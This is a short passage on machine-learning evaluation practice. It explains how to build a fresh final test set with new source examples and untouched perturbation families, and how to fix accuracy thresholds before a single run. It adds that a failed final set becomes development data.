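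The final set therefore needs new source examples and at least one family of changes that nobody has used to train or choose a model. The tester writes down the largest acceptable accuracy gap and the lowest acceptable accuracy on the original examples, then runs the chosen model once. If the model fails, the developer can study the errors and try another repair, but that set then becomes development data, and the next model needs a new final set.
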